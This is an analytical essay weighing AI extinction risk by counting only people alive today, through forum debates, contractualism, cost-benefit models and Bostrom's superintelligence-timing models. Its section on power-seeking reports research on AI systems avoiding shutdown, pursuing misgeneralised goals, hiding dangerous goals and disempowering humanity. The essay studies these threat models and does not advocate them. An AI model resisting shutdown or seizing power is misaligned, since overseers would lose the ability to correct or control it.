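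Nostalgebraist thought the calculation's 30-year window was a more serious problem. Most 23-year-olds don't die before they are 53, and if one does, the cause is unusually likely to be something that kills young people. Buses would rank above Alzheimer's disease in the same calculation, but that wouldn't show that a young man should worry more about buses. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist replied that dying young is much worse, since someone who avoids a bus today may have sixty more years to live. The reply is fair, but it supports counting the years lost to each cause over a whole lifetime, which the headline figure doesn't do.

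Another reader objected to comparing a speculative number with one based on millions of recorded deaths. If the AI estimate could be ten times too high or too low, AI's share of the risk could be anywhere from about 6% to 87%. The author answered that ordinary mortality is uncertain too, because medicine may improve or a war may break out. That is true, but mortality tables are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. The author also conceded that the AI estimates could well be biased upwards, because almost everyone who had made a serious estimate was already inclined to worry. Even so, the author's own guess was higher, with a 25% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2040.

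The 7.9% is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that humanity permanently loses power. A reader pointed out that this needn't mean everyone dies. If only half of those catastrophes were deadly, the young man's risk from AI would fall to 1.85%, or about 26% of the total.

Even so, 1.85% is a large risk. Few people would board an aircraft that had a one in fifty-four chance of crashing. The post therefore supports its author's main point, that anyone who accepts these forecasts should see AI as a danger to people alive today. It doesn't establish that AI deserves priority over everything else, and the author doubted that AI would deserve it on a purely person-affecting view. But the author expected AI to take priority if we valued the whole long-term future at only two to ten times the value of the present, which is much less weight than Bostrom gives it.

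### Whether action costs too much

Economists can put a money value on a reduction in risk. Anyone who proposes a delay must also consider the benefits of AI that people would lose in the meantime. If the distraction argument is right, focusing on extinction risk also draws attention away from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this complaint as an argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy, and directing public debate and new laws towards the future. They accept that funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also point out that more money could pay for work on both present harms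 and existential risk.

Their reply shows that the critics haven't proved a conflict, but attention is still limited. A parliament that spends a month on extinction has a month less for biased software. The argument from present lives can succeed, though, even if only some useful measures are affordable. A rule requiring companies to test whether a model helps people make pathogens could be affordable even if a worldwide ban on AGI were not.

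### Self-interest and the interests of others

The simplest reason to care about AI extinction risk is self-interest. A selfish 23-year-old who believed the figures in AISafetyIsNotLongtermist would want governments to reduce the risk. But, as the post concedes, he would have little reason to work on it himself, because one person's effort makes almost no difference to his own chance of survival. The same problem arises with climate change. Self-interest is therefore a better argument for taxes and laws than for a career in AI safety.

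Fear can also make people less willing to invest in prevention. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which people who face a risk of death or extinction become more impatient, because they would rather enjoy what they have before disaster comes. For a purely selfish person, extinction is like any other cause of death. Someone who cares about their children can partly make up for their own mortality by leaving descendants, but extinction would leave no descendants. Such a parent therefore has a reason to fear extinction that a selfish person lacks, and this reason doesn't require concern for anyone beyond the next generation or two.

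A person-affecting view adds up these losses among people who already exist. This also provides a reply to the philosophers Thorstad mentions who deny that extinction would be a catastrophe on the grounds that adding people does not make the world better. Their view would be a good reason not to mourn if humanity ended because everyone freely chose not to have children, but it has no bearing on whether it is bad to kill eight billion people who want to live.

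Thorstad also mentions the idea that our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. On an impersonal view, their happiness could in principle make up for our deaths. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians at AI companies might believe something close to this. On a person-affecting view, the replacements' happiness could not make up for our deaths, because the people who died would gain nothing from it. In this respect, someone who ignores future generations has a firmer objection to extinction than someone who adds up all the welfare that will ever exist.

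### Contractualism

According to the version of contractualism that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon made famous, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the complaints that individuals would have against it and against the alternatives. We can't combine many small complaints into one large one. People who will never exist have no complaint about never existing, so contractualists of this kind generally can't use Bostrom's calculation.

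Suppose a company builds a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Each person alive can complain that the company has exposed them to a 1% risk of death without asking them. The company's shareholders can complain about a safety rule only because it reduces or delays their profits. The first complaint seems much stronger, and it would be just as strong if the world contained a thousand people instead of eight billion. Coxon made a complaint that a contractualist would recognise when he accused his former employers of gambling with our lives.

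Contractualism gives less support for concern when the risk is very small. If the risk is one in a million, each person's complaint is about as serious as a complaint about having to drive a few hundred miles. An expected-value calculation still gives 8,000 expected deaths, but a contractualist who looks only at each person's risk in advance can't add those risks together. Other contractualists would judge the company by what its victims could say if the disaster happened, which makes the complaint much stronger. But this standard could also rule out almost every useful activity, including air travel, because almost all of them eventually kill somebody.

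### Ord's other grounds

In the second chapter of *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Ord gives five reasons to protect humanity, based on the present, the future, the past, humanity's virtues and our possible significance in the universe. In a 2019 talk, he said that the case based on the future inspires him most, but that he had included only arguments he finds compelling. Ord, a leading longtermist, therefore thinks that several arguments would support protecting humanity even if longtermism were false.

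His argument from the past concerns what we owe earlier generations. Some ten thousand generations built up the knowledge and institutions we live by, and nearly all of those people are dead, so we can't repay them. If we let humanity end, we would fail to achieve what they hoped for and betray the trust they placed in us. We would also lose every poem, temple and tradition they left behind. Someone could accept this argument without estimating how many people might live in the future. But because it appeals to more than the interests of living people, those who define longtermism broadly might count it as longtermist.

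The argument from virtue is that humanity behaves recklessly. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book, Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years, and ours has existed for about 200,000. When we plan only a couple of elections ahead, we are like a teenager who thinks only about the next eight hours and puts the rest of his life at risk. This version of the argument depends on the long future, because the teenager is foolish mainly for risking the decades ahead of him. But we can also call people reckless for endangering those around them, as we do with drunk drivers, and that criticism applies even if we set the long future aside.

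Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that it makes sense in principle to say that humanity as a whole has a character. He discusses accounts on which a group can have a virtue that none of its members has individually, for example because its institutions reliably produce good behaviour. Markets are a harder case, since they may make everyone richer without anyone in them aiming at that. Similarly, competition between AI companies may produce a reckless race even if nobody involved wants one, so it is hard to say whose vice the recklessness is.

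Sandberg notes that people could also be motivated to protect the future by individual virtues, such as gratitude to past generations, compassion and fairness towards future ones, and solidarity with the rest of humanity. An engineer who refuses to release a dangerous system out of solidarity with the people it might kill doesn't need a theory of civilisation's character or an estimate of how many people will live in the future.

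### Survival without control

The argument from present lives is weaker if AI takes control but leaves people alive. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. If AI kills everyone in only a quarter of such catastrophes, the expected number of deaths falls from 800 million to 200 million. In the rest, people lose control of their future, which could be terrible for them, but the loss to those alive today ends when they die. On an impersonal view, the harm to future people also counts, and it might continue for millions of years.

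Researchers disagree about how often disempowerment and extinction would occur together. Swoboda and colleagues read Carlsmith as describing a loss of power that ultimately leads to extinction, and they propose using "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction. But in Thorstad's version of Carlsmith's argument, the last step is only that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad adds that the philosopher Adam Bales has distinguished three kinds of disempowerment, and that many forms of it could fall well short of catastrophe.

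Anyone who uses Carlsmith's argument to show that AI endangers people alive today therefore has to explain why an AI that took power would also kill them. The usual answers are that it might take the resources we live on, or might treat us as a threat. Both are forecasts about what AI would do, which we can't derive from longtermism.

### Doubts about power-seeking

Thorstad disputes an earlier step in the case for AI risk. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about everything else that they would accept humanity's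 ruin to gain power.

Those who fear AI reply that training often gives systems the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad thinks such examples depend on the systems being very simple. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

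This is weak evidence about how a powerful system would behave, because a system can state a moral rule without following it. Thorstad himself observes that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them.

He is more persuasive about a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each one. They define the power of a state *s* as

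Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Power in this sense is the ability to get whatever one happens to want.

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. To make "tend to" precise, they shuffle the rewards among the states and count how many shuffles favour each state. An agent that has been shut down can't move to another state, so shutdown offers very few options. Under most shuffles, the agent therefore has a reason to avoid being shut down.

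An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a state worth 1, the agent will prefer to stay on. Thorstad objects that such swaps are little evidence about the agents that training will produce. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one.

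He also imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. If real agents would behave this way, we could easily make them harmless. But if they would see that Dreamland is no different from being shut down, counting options was never a good guide to their behaviour.

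These objections show that the theorem doesn't establish that AI will seek catastrophic power, but they don't show that the chance is negligible. Someone persuaded by Thorstad might still think there is a 5% chance that AI systems will seek power that ruthlessly, and a 20% chance that such systems would succeed in killing everyone. That makes a 1% chance of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths. Thorstad could fairly ask why anyone should start as high as 5%, since he thinks such a strong claim needs a strong argument. His objections to power-seeking also don't rule out extinction through weapons made with AI, because a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen already has the motive that Thorstad doubts machines would acquire.

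Thorstad's doubts may also weaken the practical case for longtermism, because longtermists have fewer ways to protect the far future if they are wrong about AI. Work on poverty or global health then looks more attractive. A longtermist could turn to other risks, or answer that even a one-in-a-billion risk from AI is worth reducing when trillions of future lives are at stake. People who count only those alive today can't argue this from future lives, and for them a one-in-a-billion risk amounts to eight expected deaths. The smaller the risk from AI is, the more the case for making it a priority depends on longtermism.

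## Cost-benefit calculations that count only people alive today

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. Several economists and philosophers have applied the same method to human extinction. Because the method is based on what living people would pay for their own safety, it can exclude future generations completely.

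### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that 10,000 people each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to get rid of it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists then put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not the sum for which anyone would agree to die.

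Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by studying the choices they make. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wages, since workers who service nuclear reactors or test new planes earn more than they would in safer jobs. European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

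The judge Richard Posner applied such figures to extinction in *Catastrophe* (2004), as did Jason Matheny in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). But Matheny's work doesn't show that the case can be made without counting future people. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* lists his analysis of asteroids among those driven by the argument that extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Shulman and Thornley think it is a mistake to include future lives when calculating a measure's cost per life saved, then compare the result with a threshold that governments meant for present lives. If governments funded everything that passed such a test, most of their citizens would object to the cost.

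### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade.

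They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Because fewer than 9 billion people are alive, each person's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. An average American's risk of dying this way in the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Their proposed package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is multiplication:

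1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and we discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, which makes their share about $517 billion.

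So the package's benefits exceed its costs even if we count only people in the United States who were born by the end of 2025. Most of the inputs are deliberately pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. The benefits are over twenty times the costs with that figure, the department's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate.

It is less clear how much of this supports spending on AI. Of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs, nearly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. Most of the pandemic spending would be worthwhile even without any extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending $32 billion a year, more than the annual cost of their pandemic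 measures. The whole package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI research achieved nothing.

If a 0.1 percentage point cut in the decade's risk is worth $646 billion, the AI part alone, at $10 billion, would pay for itself by cutting that risk by about 0.0015 points. If we count only Americans alive today, the required cut is 0.0019 points, or about one chance in 52,000.

How easy that is depends on the size of the risk. Ord's estimate of 10% per century implies a risk from AI of about 1% this decade, so the research would have to remove only about 1/540 of it. If the decade's risk is 0.1%, the research would have to remove about 1/50 of it. If the risk is one in a million, removing all of it would be worth only about half a billion dollars to living Americans, far less than the $10 billion spent.

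Ord's figure also doesn't quite fit this purpose, because it includes catastrophes that people survive, yet Shulman and Thornley treat all of them as killing at least 5 billion. They also concede that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away. Both points make the 1.85% less reliable, but the $646 billion depends on how much the package reduces the risk of mass death, not on the initial level of risk.

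### Jones's formula

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. In the first year of COVID-19, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected. Jones thinks the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger comes within twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year until then, provided that the spending reduces the risk effectively.

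Jones's formula for the best level of spending is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of an average person's remaining years divided by that person's annual consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so if those remaining years are worth $10 million, the value of life is about 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, and the best share of income is slightly below that.

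Effectiveness varies with spending, because the first measures usually achieve more than later ones. Jones therefore builds a fuller model in which a single danger arrives after ten years. His baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

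Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it.

In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, but he now writes that the danger may come over "the next decade or two". In an interview with Gilson (2026), he repeated the average of about 8% and said the answer was zero in about a third of the runs.

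### When selfish spending stops

If the risk is low enough, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's model this happens when

effectiveness of a year's GDP × years of spending × value of the removable risk < 1.

With his baseline figures, the first two terms are 0.5 and 10. Half of the risk is removable. After ten years an average American has fewer years left to lose, so the value of life falls from 180 to about 120 years of consumption. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 120, or 300, times the initial risk, which is below 1 when the risk is under 0.33%. The formula is an approximation, and solving the model exactly gives a threshold of 0.24%.

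Counting future people lowers this threshold. Jones considers a modest kind of altruism that counts one further generation, the same size as the present one. Its members would have their whole lives ahead of them, so he gives each twice the value of an average living person. Including them triples what is at stake and lowers the threshold to a third of its previous level.

| Result in Jones's model | Living people only | One future generation added |
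|---|---|---|
| Best spending in the baseline, per year | 15.8% of GDP | 29.5% of GDP |
| Average over ten million runs | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% of GDP |
| Runs in which the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% |
| Risk below which spending stops (exact arithmetic) | 0.24% | 0.08% |

On these figures, a country facing a 0.15% risk would spend nothing to reduce it if it counted only people alive today, but would spend something if it also counted their future grandchildren. Caring about one's grandchildren is a much weaker commitment than longtermism.

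However, Jones's spending percentages fail the simple cost-benefit test he begins with. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth only $25,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and cuts the risk by a third of a point, which is worth about $33,000.

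The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model includes ten years of the spending's effect on the risk, but it compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with only one year of sacrifice. Counting all ten years of sacrifice would raise both thresholds tenfold, to about 2.4% for living people only and 0.8% with one future generation added. Jones's baseline risk of 1% falls between them, so a selfish country would spend nothing in the baseline, while a country that cared about the next generation would spend something. Rough arithmetic also suggests that the best amount to spend would be zero in most of the ten million runs.

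This makes the 15.8% and 8.1% figures poor evidence for any conclusion. It doesn't affect Jones's opening point, that removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. But it makes the result much more sensitive to how much the spending reduces the risk, and Jones's baseline is extremely pessimistic about that. One per cent of a year's GDP is about $850 per person, which is worth paying if it cuts the risk by at least 0.0085 percentage points. In Jones's baseline it cuts the risk by only 0.0035 points. Shulman and Thornley assume that about 1.3% of a year's GDP would cut their pooled risk by 0.1 points, roughly twenty times as much as Jones's baseline implies for the same money. Their assumption easily justifies the spending and Jones's baseline doesn't, though both calculations count only people alive today.

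### What could be wrong with the inputs

Critics usually object that the probabilities are guesses. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises this objection to Jones's draft in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He points out that COVID-19 was plainly killing people, while the danger from AI is more speculative, and he doubts the surveys behind the usual estimates. Jones doesn't claim much precision, which is why he varied the risk in his simulations.

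Lashkari also raises the possibility that people dislike not knowing the odds. One rule for such cases is to choose the action that does best under the worst probabilities we consider plausible. The rule favours spending more if the worst case is a 10% chance of extinction, but less if the worst case is that the money does nothing. So uncertainty doesn't automatically favour caution or inaction.

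The effect of spending is harder to estimate than the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk by imagining a vast number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the number means but isn't evidence that it is right. They justify the claim by saying that one in a thousand is a low bar, which may well be true for a package made up mostly of pandemic measures.

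For AI, spending more to reduce the risk could even increase it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) observes that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If half of a budget buys useful research and the other half helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, the net effect could be zero. Jones's model treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, but Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace and might delay AI's benefits.

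Another objection is that economists measure the value of a statistical life from tiny risks, and the result may not apply to large ones. A worker who accepts $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death won't necessarily accept $100,000 for an extra 1-in-100 chance, and few people could pay $100,000 to avoid that larger risk. This is a serious problem for Jones's opening illustration. His model partly addresses it by making each further sacrifice of consumption more painful than the last.

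The objection weakens Shulman and Thornley's argument much less. Their package cuts an American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is smaller than the change economists usually ask people about. It costs about $1,200 per American over the decade, and the discounted benefit is about $1,960 per American.

### Asteroids

When economists apply these figures to extinction, they add up individual deaths. Jones's main conclusion is that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls this conclusion "incontrovertible", but she doubts that countries value everyone's survival by adding up individual deaths, and she tests this using the example of asteroids.

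An asteroid, like a hostile AI, could destroy only a city or kill everyone, and no country can protect only itself from either. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier puts the cost of American asteroid defence at a generous $3 billion and guesses that it halved the danger. Over ten years, that would cut the chance of an impact that wipes out the US population by about 1 in 83,000, saving roughly 4,000 American lives in expectation. The spending therefore implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes from Jones for comparison.

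This isn't because Americans dislike the programme. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do this work. She suggests people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. Another explanation is that each country hopes another will pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and most countries spend almost nothing.

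Chevalier's evidence is about what governments do, which can differ from what their citizens have reason to want. A government can underfund flood defences, for example, even when its citizens have good reason to want them. And if people do care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, they are even further from longtermism, since longtermists consider extinction much worse.

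The problem of who pays is more serious for AI. Chevalier notes that other countries could enjoy the benefits of American safety research without contributing. Those countries might even take more risks to get ahead if the United States restricted its own AI companies. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefits as an opportunity, since a group of countries could jointly fund measures that none of them would fund alone. On their conservative figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but well worth the cost if several rich countries shared it.

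### Whether longtermism asks for too much

Shulman and Thornley address their paper to longtermists and object that the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice today is worth a minute reduction in risk. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, or build isolated underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. Voters would soon remove the government, because it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these measures.

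Longtermists can reply that this applies only to the strong version of their view. Someone who thinks the long-term future is one key priority among several can support some spending on colonies and still keep the parks. Other moral ideas would also be ruinous if a government pursued them without limit. Concern for the world's poorest people could justify taxing rich countries until their citizens were poor too, yet few people think this discredits foreign aid. Shulman and Thornley partly accept the point, noting that longtermism is "a big tent" and that not all longtermists accept the premises that lead to the extreme policy.

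The reply saves ordinary longtermism from absurdity, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend. It can use cost-benefit analysis, which Shulman and Thornley argue would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme policy. One reason is that the best measures for protecting the far future, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save lives cheaply now. Another is that each measure reduces risk by less once others are in place. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. If safer laboratories halve the first chance, they cut the total by 0.5 percentage points. But if a detection network has already halved the second, safer laboratories cut the total by only 0.25 points.

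The argument is plausible for pandemics, where we can list the measures and see how they overlap, but it is weaker for AI. If the only way to make AI safe were to stop building it for thirty years, the cheap measures would achieve little and the difference between the two policies would be very large.

Some measures do need an appeal to future generations. A refuge that keeps a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe does almost nothing for the other 8 billion, but those few thousand might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens will pay for them out of moral commitment, as people pay to preserve wilderness they will never visit. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

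### Donors who could buy malaria nets

A government that values a life at $7 million can justify many expenses that a careful donor would reject. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends organisations that save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that this is about 2,000 times less than the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. Someone giving away their own money therefore has to ask whether AI safety research saves more lives per dollar than malaria nets.

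*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) gives an early estimate for extinction risks in general. There were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died, each would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion years of life. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce it by a hundredth. Each billion would then save about 330,000 years of life in expectation.

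Dividing one number by the other gives about $3,000 per year of life. But Lewis treated the inputs as uncertain, and his model's average was $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that reducing extinction risk is a good buy compared with extra healthcare spending in rich countries, though probably not the best buy for someone with a person-affecting view. At $9,200 per year, preventing one average death costs about $300,000, or sixty times the cost through GiveWell's charities.

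Other people made the same kind of calculation and got very different answers. One commenter on Lewis's post described an earlier model that gave about £2 per year of healthy life, but said this was probably too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. Another considered AI alone, assuming a 10% chance that it kills everyone within fifty years and that an extra $1 billion of research would reduce that chance to 9.9%. On those assumptions, the research would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. The commenter was "probably not quite as optimistic as this" but still preferred AI safety to poverty reduction as a way to help people alive now or born within the commenter's lifetime.

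These estimates value living people in much the same way, but they rest on different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. We can compare those assumptions by converting each into the reduction in risk from spending $1 billion.

| Source | Assumption | Cut per $1 billion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | A year's American GDP cuts AI risk from 1% to 0.75% | About 0.00001 |
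| Lewis | $1 billion cuts one year's extinction risk by about a hundredth | About 0.0001 |
| Shulman and Thornley, conservative case | $400 billion cuts the pooled risk by 0.1 points | 0.00025 |
| Commenter on Lewis's post | $1 billion cuts a 10% risk from AI by a hundredth | 0.1 |

A donor who gave $1 billion to GiveWell's charities would save 200,000 people, at $5,000 per life. To match that with the same money, AI safety work would have to cut the chance that everyone dies by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000. Malaria nets mostly save young children, who have more years left than the average person, so a donor who counts years of life should require a reduction roughly twice as large. Only the last row of the table meets this standard. Shulman and Thornley's package comfortably passes the government's test but falls short of this one by a factor of ten.

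The first three rows shouldn't discourage a donor too much. Jones's figure is for a programme costing trillions of dollars, and Shulman and Thornley's is for one dominated by pandemics. A donor needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve in a small field, where the cheapest opportunities may still be available. Shulman and Thornley estimated that, when they wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI.

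That advantage shrinks as the field grows. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* suggests that $10 billion might be enough to cut existential risk by one percentage point, which would save lives about twenty times more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. Cutting it by another point might cost over $100 billion, and the advantage would then be less than twofold. A donor who ignores future people could therefore reasonably give to AI safety until other donors had funded the good projects, then return to malaria nets. A longtermist would have reason to keep giving to AI safety long after that.

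## Models of how long to delay superintelligence

Spending on safety costs people money, but some people may die because of a delay. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, might find cures for most of what kills us. About 170,000 people die every day, so anyone who counts only the living has to ask how many of them would die because of a pause. If we count every generation that might ever live, a safer launch far outweighs those deaths. Two people who both fear extinction can therefore disagree by decades about how long to wait.

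### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out which launch date would be best for people alive today. In reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may sensibly accept the danger because he will soon die without surgery. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play.

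His first model compares launching now with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and if medicine could keep everyone at that rate, the average remaining life would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, each person's expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 97%.

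The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It rises again if life also gets better. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> measure how good a year of life is. With a gain of only 20 years but a life twice as good, the limit is 67%.

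Bostrom works out what follows if only the welfare of existing people matters, a view few people hold without qualification. He doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. He leaves the impersonal view for future work and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Choosing a date

In practice, developers could wait while researchers made the system safer. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting improves the odds of a successful launch, but some people die before it happens. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

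(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1/40, *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400, and *r* measures the speed of safety progress. *r* equals −ln(1 − *g*), where *g* is the fraction of the risk that a year's work removes. When *g* is 10%, the formula gives 18.6% as the risk of killing everyone at which people should go ahead. They should therefore delay a system that starts with a 20% risk by eight months, and one that starts at 50% by about nine years.

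The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the third adds one assumption to those of the column before it.

| Starting risk | Risk removed each year | Simplest timing model | 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Mild risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | None | 4.4 months |
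| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 99% | 1% | 35.5 years | 97.0 years | 48.3 years | 50.1 years |

Very slow safety progress often favours an early launch. If researchers remove only 1% of the risk each year, a 50% risk is still about 45% after ten years, and by then more than a fifth of the people in the model have died. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the safety work is soon done. The delays are longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

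Discounting means caring less about a year of life because it comes later. At 3% a year, the long life after a successful launch is worth about 33 years today, compared with 18 for an ordinary life. That lowers the highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%. A better life after the launch usually makes the best launch date earlier again, but only up to a point. Once that life is good enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the date, which then depends mainly on the chance of living to receive it.

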